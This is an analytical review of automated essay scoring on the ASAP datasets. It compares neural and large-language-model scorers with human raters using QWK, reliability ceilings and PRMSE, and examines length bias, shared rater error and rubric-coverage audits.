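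These averages are not strictly comparable. The Kaggle results come from the unreleased test set, and the later ones from the public essays. The Kaggle average also covered nine sets of scores, because it counted content and conventions on Prompt 2 separately. The established engines had their lowest median on conventions. Uto's BERT scorer had slightly different targets from the others. A difference of 0.003 is therefore meaningless, and even a difference of 0.06 partly reflects the change of test.

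NPCR beat the best of the nine established engines in 2012 by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 QWK on Prompts 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8. On Prompts 2, 3 and 7 it was almost level, with QWKs of 0.750, 0.756 and 0.838 against 0.74, 0.75 and 0.84. Part of the gain on Prompt 6 may come from essays that are easier to score, because the two human raters also agree more on the public set (0.776) than they did on the 2012 test set (0.74).

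A flat average could mean that scorers have nearly reached the highest QWK that noisy human grades allow, or that they have stopped improving well short of it.

### How high a score is possible?

Uto (2026) tried to settle this with classical test theory, which treats a rater's score as the essay's true score plus a random error. The theory assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores or to each other. Let V be the variance of the true scores and E the variance of one rater's errors. The reliability of a single rater's scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects true scores, is

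ρ₁ = V / (V + E).

Averaging two raters halves the error variance, so the reliability of the average is

ρ₂ = V / (V + E/2).

A sum has the same reliability as an average.

Now take a perfect scorer, one that outputs each essay's true score. The raters' errors are unrelated to the true scores, so its covariance with the two-rater average is V. Its correlation with that average is

V / √[V × (V + E/2)] = √ρ₂.

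If the scorer's grades also have the same mean and spread as the target, QWK approximately equals the correlation. Uto calls √ρ₂ the theoretical ceiling, which is less than 1 because the target contains errors that no scorer can predict.

For an exam program that wants to replace one rater, a perfect scorer is an unnecessarily high standard. Uto therefore also considers a scorer that makes errors of its own, with the same variance as one rater's. Its correlation with the two-rater average is

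V / √[(V + E) × (V + E/2)] = √(ρ₁ × ρ₂).

This is the human-like ceiling. In effect, it estimates how well a third rater would agree with the average of the first two. Although it is called a ceiling, a scorer can exceed it by making smaller errors than a rater does.

For example, the figures for Prompt 1 are close to what we get if V is 72 and E is 28. One rater's reliability is then 0.72, which is also the expected QWK between two raters. The reliability of their average is 72/86 = 0.837. A perfect scorer's QWK with that average would be √0.837 = 0.91, and a third rater's would be √(0.72 × 0.837) = 0.78. A machine with a QWK of 0.75 would exceed the QWK between two raters but still be less accurate than a human rater.

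Uto tested the theory on simulated essays with known true scores, running 100 repetitions at each of five levels of rater error. With the least reliable raters, human–human QWK was only 0.48, but a perfect scorer still reached 0.80, close to the 0.81 predicted by the formula. The less reliable the raters are, the more human–human QWK understates what a scorer could achieve.

The next table gives Uto's estimates for the public ASAP essays alongside the results for BERT and NPCR.

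| Prompt | Human–human | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | BERT | NPCR | NPCR minus human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.721 | 0.777 | 0.915 | 0.803 | 0.856 | +0.079 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.855 | 0.947 | 0.698 | 0.750 | −0.105 |
| 3 | 0.769 | 0.818 | 0.932 | 0.647 | 0.756 | −0.062 |
| 4 | 0.851 | 0.885 | 0.959 | 0.764 | 0.851 | −0.034 |
| 5 | 0.753 | 0.804 | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.847 | +0.043 |
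| 6 | 0.776 | 0.824 | 0.935 | 0.777 | 0.858 | +0.034 |
| 7 | 0.721 | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.838 | +0.060 |
| 8 | 0.629 | 0.697 | 0.879 | 0.723 | 0.779 | +0.082 |
| Average | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.817 | +0.012 |

The gap between the first two columns measures the effect of the unequal comparison. A third rater no better than the first two would have a QWK about 0.05 higher against their average than they have with each other. A machine's lead over the human raters therefore suggests it is better than they are only if the lead exceeds about 0.05.

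On the three summed prompts, this correction removes the engines' apparent lead in 2012 and leaves them about level with human raters. The median engine had QWKs of 0.78, 0.77 and 0.68 on Prompts 1, 7 and 8, where the human-like ceilings are 0.78, 0.78 and 0.70. The test essays differed, so this comparison is approximate, but a typical engine seems to have been about as accurate as one rater on those tasks before neural scorers arrived. BERT passes the human-like ceiling on only these three prompts, while NPCR passes it on five.

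NPCR is still well below the theoretical ceiling, by 0.11 on average, which suggests that a flat average does not mean the problem is solved. But the estimated ceiling depends on the raters' errors being independent, and shared errors would make the true ceiling lower.

NPCR's figures may not be directly comparable with Uto's ceilings, because NPCR appears to have trained and tested on the official grades, while the ceilings assume an average or a sum of the raters' scores. On Prompt 2, if the official grade is the first rater's score alone, a human-like scorer should reach about 0.81, the agreement between two raters, rather than 0.855. NPCR's 0.750 is still well short of that. On Prompts 3 to 6, the official grade was usually the higher score, and Uto's formulas do not cover this case. NPCR falls 0.034 below the ceiling on Prompt 4 and exceeds it by 0.034 on Prompt 6, and margins this small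 could easily change with the right ceiling.

### Large language models

Large language models need far fewer graded essays, and their results on ASAP have improved quickly. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) developed a method for scoring interviews of applicants to healthcare courses, then tried it on the stories written for Prompts 7 and 8. ASAP raters had graded these stories separately for traits such as ideas, organisation and conventions. The method uses Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to score each trait as a separate task, giving it the rubric and three graded examples of low, medium and high quality.

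They compared it with older language models and with RMTS, a system from 2025. In RMTS, a large model writes a justification for each score, and a smaller model fine-tuned on human grades uses that justification to predict the score. The figures are QWKs averaged over the separate qualities, so they are not comparable with the whole-essay figures above.

| Scorer | Prompt 7 | Prompt 8 |
|---|---|---|
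| Two human raters | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5, one example | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2, one example | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4, no examples | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4, three examples and a generic rubric | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4, three examples and the ASAP rubric | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| RMTS, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Without examples, Llama 4 performed worse than the raters on both prompts. With three examples, it performed better than them. Removing the examples hurt its performance more than replacing the detailed rubric with a generic one. While developing their models on the interviews, the researchers found that the models tended to give scores that were too high, and that a balanced set of examples helped correct this. The examples probably help in the same way on ASAP.

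This result is impressive because three graded essays are a tiny fraction of the 1,569 in the public set for Prompt 7. But Llama 4's lead over the raters on that prompt is only 0.02. If the target combined both raters' scores, as ASAP targets often do, a lead that small would disappear in a fair comparison. The lead of 0.13 on Prompt 8 is more convincing. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood chose the two prompts because stories about patience and laughter resemble the interpersonal skills in their interviews. Most engines also beat human–human QWK on these prompts in 2012, so the results don't show how Llama 4 would perform on the harder ones, Prompts 2, 3 and 4.

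Fine-tuning still helped on Prompt 7, where RMTS was well ahead. Uto reports that in earlier research, BERT-based scorers also tended to outperform large language models when trained on enough graded essays.

Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*. They gave it the rubric and sample graded papers for Prompt 1 and had it score a subset of the essays twice. The two sets of scores were highly consistent, but the researchers published no figure for agreement with the human grades, and they acknowledge that consistency does not imply validity.

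Neither GPT-5.2 nor Llama 4 Maverick is among the strongest models of late 2026, so these results may understate what language models can now do on ASAP.

### The answer for each prompt

Neural scorers have matched a single human rater on Prompts 1, 7 and 8. BERT and NPCR both score above the human-like ceiling on all three, NPCR by at least 0.06. The targets on these prompts were sums of the raters' scores, so Uto's method suits them well, except for some Prompt 8 essays that the state scored under a special rule.

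Neural scorers have probably matched human raters on Prompts 5 and 6 too, but this conclusion relies on NPCR, whose target was usually the higher of the two raters' scores. Exact agreement also supports it for Prompt 5. In 2012 the median engine matched the resolved score on 68 per cent of those essays, while the raters matched each other on 59 per cent. On Prompt 6 the two figures were almost equal, at 64 and 63 per cent.

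On Prompt 4, NPCR nearly matches human raters. Its 0.851 equals the agreement between the two raters, but a third rater would probably do slightly better against the same target. On Prompt 3, NPCR falls just below human–human agreement and further below the human-like ceiling. On Prompt 2, where the comparison is cleanest, the raters are still clearly ahead.

NPCR's QWK is higher on Prompt 4 (0.851) than on Prompt 8 (0.779). It still beats the human raters on Prompt 8, because they agreed with each other so poorly, and fails to beat them on Prompt 4, because they agreed so well. Prompt 2 is different because NPCR's QWK there is its lowest on any prompt, although the human raters agreed better on it than on any other except Prompt 4.

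## How good a standard is the human score?

When NPCR's score differs from the official grade, QWK counts the difference as the machine's error, but sometimes the grade is wrong. Supporters of automated scoring can argue that this happens often, and that a machine could be more accurate than the people whose scores it has to match.

### How raters go wrong

Some raters are consistently harsher than others, and some avoid the ends of the scale. Some let one impressive quality raise the grade for everything else, or judge an essay against the one they have just read. Their standards can also drift over time. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, lists all these faults and points out that a computer applies the same criteria to every essay. A neural network with fixed weights gives an essay the same score every time, though large language models can vary a little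 between runs. Exams also need many human judgements. In 2012, more than 655,000 people took the GRE and wrote two essays each.

Raters still differ after training. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, analysed a German test that foreign students take to enter university. Twenty-nine licensed and monitored raters scored the writing of 1,359 candidates, with two raters per candidate. The gap between the harshest and the most lenient rater was about a third as wide as the gap between the strongest and the weakest candidate. Eckes also cites Hoyt and Kerns's meta-analysis of 79 studies covering many kinds of rating, in which raters accounted for an average of 37 per cent of the variation in scores.

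Such differences can change grades. In England, the "definitive" grade is the one based on senior examiners' marks. A student's chance of receiving it ranges from 96 per cent in a mathematics qualification to 52 per cent in an English language and literature qualification, according to the exam regulator's *Marking consistency metrics*. This measure accepts only one mark as correct for each answer, and the chances would be somewhat higher if it allowed for answers with more than one legitimate mark.

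Other evidence is more favourable to raters. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) compares 644,670 scores from 1,329 American raters with scores that experts had given the same responses. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average gap was 0.15 points, so the raters matched the experts at least 85 per cent of the time. As a group they did not become less accurate over the weeks, and the evening shift was only 0.012 points worse than the day shift. Differences between raters explained 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy. That figure is weak evidence about severity, because a rater who is always slightly harsh has the same average gap as one who is always slightly lenient. But with gaps this small, large differences in severity are unlikely. The responses were short, however, and full essays leave more room for judgement.

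Researchers disagree about how much these faults matter for students. Wind (2018), in *Examining the Impacts of Rater Effects in Performance Assessments*, concluded that raters' severity and preference for middle scores substantially affect estimates of achievement. Measurement Incorporated describes research in which drift across several rounds of testing had a net effect of less than one scaled score point on a student's result. Both findings could be right, since a change in essay scoring has less effect when the essay is a small part of a test.

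Exam boards can also correct some of these faults without machine scoring. Eckes found that individual raters were fairly consistent in their overall ratings, so a statistical model can estimate how harsh each one is and adjust the grades. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that essay raters' severity drifted towards the mean over five successive periods, so these estimates need regular updating.

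### Random error and shared error

A tired rater may miss a good argument and give an essay a 3 instead of a 4. Another rater will probably notice the argument but make a mistake elsewhere. Averaging independent scores reduces these random errors. Training a machine on many essays has a similar effect, because the machine can't learn a pattern from errors unrelated to the text.

*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment on spoken English in which a scorer trained on perfect scores did no better than one trained on noisier scores. A machine can therefore be more accurate than the raters it learned from. This is the best argument that a high QWK understates the machine's quality.

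The argument fails if raters make the same mistake on the same kinds of essay. On a hypothetical large exam scored from 0 to 6, a correctly applied rubric would split the essays equally among scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Half of the essays at each level are long, and every rater gives long essays one point too many. Each rater also makes random errors that add a point to a quarter of the essays and subtract a point from another quarter.

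Three machines make no random errors. The first follows the rubric exactly, the second gives the undeserved point to half of the long essays, and the third gives it to all of them.

| Scorer | Essays with the wrong score | Mean squared difference from a rater | QWK with a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 63% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Machine that follows the rubric | 0% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Machine that copies the fault half the time | 25% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
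| Machine that always copies the fault | 50% | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Randomly shuffling the scores would give the same mean squared difference, 3.5, for every machine, so QWK rises only because the machine copies more of the fault. By QWK, the perfect machine seems worse than a human rater, and the machine that overmarks half the essays seems much better. Adding half a point to all the perfect machine's scores, to match the raters' average, would raise its QWK only to 0.77.

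Adding more raters would not expose a bias that they all share. A true score is the average from a very large pool of raters, so if the whole pool favours long essays, a long essay's true score includes the undeserved point. Uto's ceilings assume that raters' errors are independent, and Uto acknowledges that shared biases could make the real ceiling lower. NPCR beats the human-like ceiling on Prompts 1, 7 and 8, so it predicts the raters' average well, but it could be predicting their shared bias too.

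There is some evidence that machines learn raters' faults. Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, used data from a large writing assessment to examine faults such as severity and a preference for middle scores, and concluded that a scorer trained on ratings with these faults may reproduce them. Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018), in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, looked for signs of bias in the comments that raters wrote to justify their scores. They found that bias played an important role in automated scoring and proposed removing suspect essays from the training set. Removing them could help with individual raters' biases, but if all the raters share a habit, few unaffected scores will be left to train on.

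A fault in human scoring affects the machine more when many raters share it. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* gives the example of a task that asks students to defend an energy source using a table of facts. A rater who agrees with the student might overlook missing facts. If raters' beliefs vary, these errors partly cancel and the machine learns little from them. If most raters favour solar power, the machine can learn to reward essays that favour it.

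Training can give raters shared habits as well as remove individual ones. Two raters from one team could agree closely because they had learned the same misreading of the rubric. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* reports that Baird and colleagues, studying English exams, attributed 8 to 16 per cent of the variation in accuracy to the team in which a rater had trained. In the American data, the team explained less than 1 per cent.

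### Correcting for random error

An exam can estimate how closely a machine's scores match the true scores even though nobody can observe a true score directly. The measure is called the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). With M for the machine's score and T for the true score,

PRMSE = 1 − mean of (M − T)² / variance of T.

A value of 1 means the machine predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the average score.

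The calculation requires some essays with two human scores. If raters' errors are random, half the mean squared difference between two raters is the error variance of one rater. In the imaginary exam, this is 1.00/2 = 0.50. The raters' scores have a variance of 2.00, so the true scores have a variance of 2.00 − 0.50 = 1.50. The perfect machine's mean squared difference from a rater is 1.00. Subtracting the rater's random error leaves 0.50, so the machine's PRMSE is 1 − 0.50/1.50 = 0.67, the same as another rater's. The machine that always copies the fault has a mean squared difference of 0.50, all of it the rater's random error. Its PRMSE is a perfect 1 because the calculation removes random error but not shared error.

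Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which estimates how well a scorer predicts true scores, works well when human error is random. Loukina and colleagues simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores and compared one scorer with pairs of more and less consistent raters. The scorer's average correlation with the pair's mean score was 0.69 for the least consistent raters and 0.86 for the most consistent, although its own scores never changed. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. Subtracting human-human agreement from machine-human agreement did not solve the problem, because it ranked some nearly perfect scorers below mediocre ones.

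Uto's reliability figures allow a rough version of this correction for ASAP. On Prompt 1, dividing NPCR's QWK of 0.856 by the theoretical ceiling of 0.915 gives an estimated correlation of 0.94 with the true scores. Squaring that correlation gives 0.88, which is the share of the variation in true scores that NPCR accounts for and the highest PRMSE it could reach after rescaling. The share for one rater is lower, at 0.72. On Prompt 2, where the official grade is a single rater's score, the rater's share is higher, at about 0.81 compared with about 0.69 for NPCR.

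Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 responses with two scores each, or about 500 if the correlation between raters is above 0.65. ASAP has enough for every prompt except Prompt 8, which has 723 public essays and a correlation between raters of about 0.63. They also assume that a rater's error is unrelated to the essay, which is doubtful. In the American study of short responses, 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy depended on which response the raters were scoring.

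Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that exam programs have no agreed minimum for PRMSE. They mention a test item with a QWK of 0.86 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. Under the formulas, the same scores cannot produce both figures, so the figures probably came from different samples or from a poor estimate of rater error. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) avoids a fixed minimum by comparing an AI grader's PRMSE with that of a second human rater.

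### French essays with up to 55 raters

A more direct way to reduce random error is to ask many people to score each essay. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, did this for the TCF, a French test used for purposes such as citizenship and immigration to Canada. They trained eight scorer designs on 27,683 essays, most of which had two human ratings. The designs used CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, alone or with measures such as the number of errors and the variety of vocabulary. The scorers placed each essay at one of six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2.

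They then tested the scorers on 961 other essays, each rated by 9 to 55 people. For comparison, they picked two of each essay's raters at random.

| Scorer | Exact, main set | QWK, main set | Exact, 961 essays | QWK, 961 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best machine | 60% | 0.89 | 67% | 0.92 |
| Human raters | 75% | 0.91 | 59% and 65% | 0.88 and 0.89 |

The raters did better than the machine on the main set partly because their own scores had helped to determine the reference level. On the 961 essays where each rater had little influence on that level, the machine did better. This is strong evidence that a machine can predict the judgement of a large pool of raters better than one trained person can, at least on this exam.

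Noisy grades had also made the machine look less accurate than it was. On the main set, it placed about 56 per cent of the C2 essays a level too low. It did much better at C2 on the 961 essays, and Wilkens and colleagues suggest that raters may find that level especially hard to judge consistently.

The machines' advantage looks even larger on the 791 essays in the main set where the two raters differed by two levels, but much of the gap comes from how the researchers selected these essays. The leading designs had a QWK of 0.81 or 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the raters, and were within one level on 91 to 94 per cent of essays, compared with 57 per cent. When two raters disagree this much, at least one of them must be wrong. If one says A2 and the other says B2, both can be within one level only if the correct level is B1. A machine that always chose the level in between would be within one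 level almost every time.

The machines did slightly better than always choosing the middle level, with a mean squared error of 0.84 to 0.91 rather than about 1. But they gave the exact level for only 35 to 37 per cent of these essays, compared with 60 to 66 per cent of those on which the raters agreed. Among the 961 essays, too, raters agreed less often on those that four leading designs all got wrong (63 per cent) than on those all four got right (78 per cent). Machine scores are therefore least reliable on many of the essays where raters most need help.

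The human ratings also exposed a fault in the machine that the raters did not have. Some essays had many spelling mistakes but were fluent and had good syntax. Raters placed them at B1, while the machine placed them at A1, two levels lower. A larger pool of raters makes such differences easier to detect, but even 55 raters cannot reveal a fault they all share.

### Standards outside the rater

To find a fault that human and machine scores share, researchers need evidence of writing ability that does not come from the same judgements. Under a framework that Williamson and colleagues published in 2012, they check whether machine scores relate to other sections of a test, and to outside measures of the same ability, in the same way as human scores do. According to Wilkens and colleagues, the framework's developers acknowledged that human and machine scores seldom differ in this respect. Wilkens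 and colleagues could not check this for the TCF because they had no access to such measures.

*Validation of automated scoring for learning progression-aligned Next Generation Science Standards*, which concerns short science answers, lists comparison with external measures as one of three ways to validate machine scores but uses only the other two: comparing machine scores with human ones and examining how disagreements arise. The greatest threats to validity came from tasks that demanded more sophisticated arguments and from rubrics that required human interpretation. In these cases, human scores are also harder to defend as a standard.

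A second essay by the same student is the most natural outside measure, because it shows whether the first score reflects a lasting ability or only one performance. The TCF's main set partly uses this idea, since an essay's level usually came from the candidate's results on three writing tasks. But if raters favour long essays and the same students write at length each time, the second score will have the same bias. A machine that copies this bias will then predict the second score better than one that follows the rubric.

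Course grades draw on months of work and on a teacher's knowledge of the student, but they may also reflect effort and attendance, and teachers can share the raters' preferences. Multiple-choice tests of reading or grammar don't need raters, but they also don't require students to develop an argument. Scores from a machine that mainly measured grammar could therefore correlate better with a grammar test than human scores do, and still be a worse measure of essay quality.

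Even with a good outside measure, a machine's consistency can hide what it misses. Random error multiplies a score's correlation with another measure by the square root of the score's reliability. Suppose raters' scores would correlate 0.60 with later course grades if they had no random error, and one rater's reliability is 0.72, as on Prompt 1. That rater's scores will then correlate 0.60 × √0.72 = 0.51 with the grades. A machine with no random error would predict grades equally well even if the qualities it measured correlated only 0.51 with them. To find out whether it had missed part of what raters see, researchers would have to compare it with the average of many raters, whose correlation with grades would approach 0.60.

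None of these comparisons is possible with ASAP, because its public files contain essays and their scores but no second essay linked to the same student, no course grades and no results from other tests.

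## Does the machine's score depend on what the rubric asks for?

Researchers can also use ASAP's essays and rubrics to check a scorer's rubric coverage, meaning how much it responds to each criterion in the rubric. A high QWK does not guarantee good coverage.

Suppose a rubric asks only for well-supported reasons, and raters find 50 letters strong and 50 weak. Of the strong letters, 45 are long, and of the weak ones, 45 are short. A program that calls every long letter strong and every short one weak agrees with the raters on 90 of the 100 letters, which gives a QWK of 0.80. It misgrades only the five short letters with good reasons and the five long letters without them. Training on human scores does little to prevent this, because a scorer can reduce its squared error by learning either what causes the grade or something that usually accompanies it.

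### Essay length

On ASAP, longer essays usually get higher grades. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, found an average correlation of 0.70 between length and score, and only Prompt 8 had a rather low correlation. They also showed how easily a network can use length. A recurrent network produces a list of numbers after each word, and earlier scorers averaged these lists over the essay, which hides its length. Jeon and Strube instead divided the total by the average length of all essays on the task, so longer essays produced larger numbers. This change raised a simple network's mean QWK from 0.736 to 0.766, level with the best earlier neural scorers in their comparison.

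This evidence is weaker than it looks because about 70 per cent of the gain came from Prompt 8, where length and score are least related. The average gain on the other seven prompts was 0.01. XLNet, a pretrained language model, gained almost nothing from the change, either because length did not help it score essays or because it could already infer length.

Scores based on length alone can agree fairly well with human scores, though. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) reports a QWK of 0.523 on ASAP from scaling essay lengths to each prompt's score range, so that the shortest essay gets the lowest score and the longest the highest. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, worked with 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0 and used 100 human-scored essays to set the length cutoffs between grades. Scoring by length then reached 0.688, not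 far below the 0.745 between human raters. Fine-tuned scorers reach 0.78 to 0.80 on ASAP 2.0, so they must be using more than length.

Rangel and Davalos also gave the rubric, but no graded essays, to 18 language models with downloadable weights. None did better than essay length alone, and the best reached 0.604. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

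Some designers use essay length in scoring on purpose. Chakravarty argued that because length predicts ASAP scores, a scorer should receive the word count as a sign of quality. Rangel and Davalos combined length with the average score from their three best models and reached a QWK of 0.758, slightly above the human raters' QWK. In one version of their formula, an essay that all three models score 3 gets a 3 if it has 340 words and a 4 if it has 610. They advise against using length this way for consequential decisions.

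To see what remains when length is controlled, we can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely human and machine scores would agree among essays of equal length. With h for the human score, m for the machine's and l for length,

r(hm, given l) = (r_hm − r_hl × r_ml) / √[(1 − r_hl²)(1 − r_ml²)].

For the median model in the ASAP 2.0 experiment, the correlation was 0.53 between human and machine scores, 0.73 between human scores and essay length, and 0.42 between machine scores and length. Controlling for length with the partial correlation formula lowers the human-machine correlation to 0.36, matching the median Rangel and Davalos report. That is a drop of about a third, but the models' scores clearly still reflect something besides length.

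The models' scores correlate less with essay length than human scores do, but random error would have a similar effect. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) found correlations with length of 0.47 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 0.71 for humans on ASAP 2.0, and inferred that the model keeps more strictly to the rubric's content criteria. If a model's scores were just human scores plus noise, their correlation with length would equal the model's correlation with human scores multiplied by the human scores' correlation with length. For the median model above, that is 0.53 × 0.73 = 0.39, close to the observed 0.42. For Llama it is about 0.43, slightly less than the observed 0.47. These figures are therefore not evidence that the models are better than people at ignoring length.

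Length is somewhat relevant, because the rubric for Prompt 1 asks for "fully elaborated reasons with specific details", and elaboration takes words. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) examined answers written by language models and found that, within a single question, longer answers scored higher because they covered more of the rubric, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one group of writers produced answers 2.3 times as long as the other's, and the two groups' average scores were almost equal. Length can therefore predict coverage among answers in one style but fail to predict it when the style changes.

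Human raters may also overvalue length. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* reports that length affected highly trained raters' scores beyond what the writers' language proficiency explained. Li and Ng point out that the link between length and score could disappear in homework with a limit of, say, 500 to 600 words. A scorer that relied on that link would then lose much of its accuracy.

### Reading tests among the essays

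Besides his objection to ASAP over length, Perelman complains that Shermis and Hamner never defined their construct, the testing specialists' term for the ability a test is meant to measure. He argues that half of the prompts do not measure writing at all.

On Prompts 3 and 4, the top score requires a student to show an understanding of the text's complexities, address the question, use what the text states and implies, and go beyond its literal meaning. The description does not cover organisation or style. The materials for Prompts 5 and 6 explicitly describe them as reading tests and include a different scale for writing.

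For Prompt 6, on docking airships at the Empire State Building, the scoring notes list eight obstacles, including flammable gases, violent air currents and a law against airships in the area. Perelman is fairly confident that, even with only one programming class, taken in 1967, he could write a program that scored these responses well by counting key words and their synonyms. Jeon and Strube's comparison gives this some indirect support. A method that matches strings of characters did better than their best network on Prompts 5 and 6 and about equally well on Prompt 4. Jeon and Strube suspect that raters on such tasks mainly look for specific information from the source.

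One of the project's managers replied that states classify even these short pieces as essays. A supporter of machine scoring can add that a scorer should be judged on its assigned task. If the rubric for Prompt 6 requires obstacles, a program that finds obstacles follows the rubric more closely than one that measures length. The program would still need to account for how the student uses the words. "The gas could burn, so docking was dangerous" and "the gas could burn, so docking was easy" share almost all their key words, but only the first describes an obstacle.

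I think the reply succeeds for a state that wants to automate Prompt 6, but it doesn't make Prompt 6 evidence about writing.

NPCR beat Uto's estimate for an extra human rater on five prompts. Two are reading tests, two are stories, and only one, Prompt 1, is a persuasive task.

### Auditing a scorer on Prompt 1

The letter about computers has the kind of rubric that critics of machine scoring have in mind. The table lists the rubric's criteria, then two qualities that are not in the rubric. Each test changes one quality without changing the length and compares the scores before and after.

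| Criterion | What could show it in the letter | Can a scorer detect it? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear position | A sentence for or against computers | Yes | Replace that sentence with a neutral one |
| Elaborated reasons | Explanation after each reason | Partly; the amount is easier to detect than the substance | Replace the explanation with a restatement of the reason |
| Specific details | Names, numbers, examples | Partly; ASAP's codes hide some names | Swap relevant details for equally specific irrelevant ones |
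| Organisation | Order of ideas, introduction, conclusion | Partly; ASAP has no paragraph marks | Shuffle the sentences in the middle |
| Fluency and transitions | Sentence structure, linking words | Mostly | Exchange "however" and "therefore" |
| Persuasive support | Reasons that bear on the position | Uncertain | Replace a reason with a non sequitur |
| Awareness of audience | Greeting, appeals to readers' concerns | The greeting, yes; the fit, uncertain | Keep the greeting but aim the appeals at other readers |
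| Spelling and grammar (excluded) | Errors | Yes | Correct the errors; the score should not change |
| Factual truth (not mentioned) | Claims a reader could check | Depends on the model's knowledge | Make a true claim false and see whether raters and machine react alike |

Finding the parts of an argument is easier than judging them. Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, trained a network to mark these parts in a large collection of student essays. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed parts and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for positions, 0.93 for evidence and 0.82 for counterclaims. A part counted as found if the network's version overlapped with more than half of it. But when people rated how effective each part was, their kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.32. A scorer can't learn to recognise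 good reasoning reliably from ratings that vary so much. Marking the parts of the argument raised the QWK of Ormerod's essay scorer only from 0.860 to 0.868.

A test of reasoning has to break the reasoning while leaving the surface of the argument intact. A student might write, "Computers bring families together, because a webcam lets a grandmother abroad see her grandchildren." An edited version could read, "Computers bring families together, because a webcam abroad costs a grandmother more than her grandchildren." The edited version keeps the position, the "because" and much of the vocabulary, but its reason doesn't support the position. If the score stays the same after several such edits, the scorer is probably responding to the form of the argument.

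Factual accuracy is harder to audit because it isn't in the Prompt 1 rubric. A rater with no time to look up an invented statistic may credit it as a specific detail, and a machine that does the same is following the rubric as written. But raters would probably object to a letter claiming that email takes three weeks to arrive, so the machine's response to a false claim should be compared with raters' response to the same claim. Accuracy matters much more to the grade on Prompts 3 to 6, where many of the facts can be checked against the source text.

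A greeting is weak evidence that a student is aware of the audience. Li and Ng's sample letter opens with "Dear local newspaper", which they count as some awareness of audience, but they find it unclear whether the student wants the editor to do anything. A machine scorer could learn to give credit for the greeting alone. A better test would be to rewrite the letter's reasons to appeal to classmates while keeping the greeting. Both the raters and the machine should then give the letter a lower score.

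### What controlled edits can show

*Beyond Agreement* (2024) turned this kind of audit into a general method. It drew three qualities from the rubrics of major English tests: accuracy of grammar and mechanics, complexity of language, and organisation. It then used language models and fixed rules to edit essays so that a change in score could be traced to one quality. The list omits truth and fit to audience, and it covers the quality of the reasoning only through the essay's logical structure.

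The edits need checking because a rewrite meant to damage organisation may also make the prose less fluent. In *Inside the Scorer* (2026), a study of 25 language models, two graders compared each original with its degraded version and named the criterion that had changed. Both named the intended criterion every time, which confirms the main effect of each edit, though smaller side effects could remain.

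The same researchers also tried to steer the models by shifting their internal activity in a direction associated with each criterion. The direction for the relevance of arguments never had a significant effect of its own. The models may lack a usable representation of relevance, or the method may work only for surface qualities of the language. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and their scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with the reference scores. Models trained to follow a rubric could do better.

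### Scores for separate traits

Another approach is to have the machine score each criterion separately and compare each score with a human score for the same criterion. ASAP++, a 2018 extension of ASAP, makes this possible by adding human scores for traits such as ideas, organisation and conventions.

Huynh and colleagues measured agreement on these traits with Kendall's τ, which compares how two sets of scores order each pair of essays. It is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. With examples and added context, GPT-4o's τ on Prompt 1 was 0.55 for ideas, word choice and sentence fluency, 0.54 for organisation and 0.47 for conventions. On Prompts 4 and 6, it was highest for content (0.70 and 0.68) and lowest for language (0.64 and 0.55).

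Li and Ng expect traits that depend on content to be much harder to score than grammar or fluency. These figures show no such gap, which is encouraging for language models. But the near-equal results on Prompt 1 could also arise if the model bases all four trait scores on one general impression of the essay. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that human trait scores on the first ASAP task correlate strongly with essay length, so even a measure as crude as length could agree fairly well with several of them at once. A more demanding test would use essays with good ideas and poor organisation, or the reverse, and check whether the machine scores the stronger trait higher.

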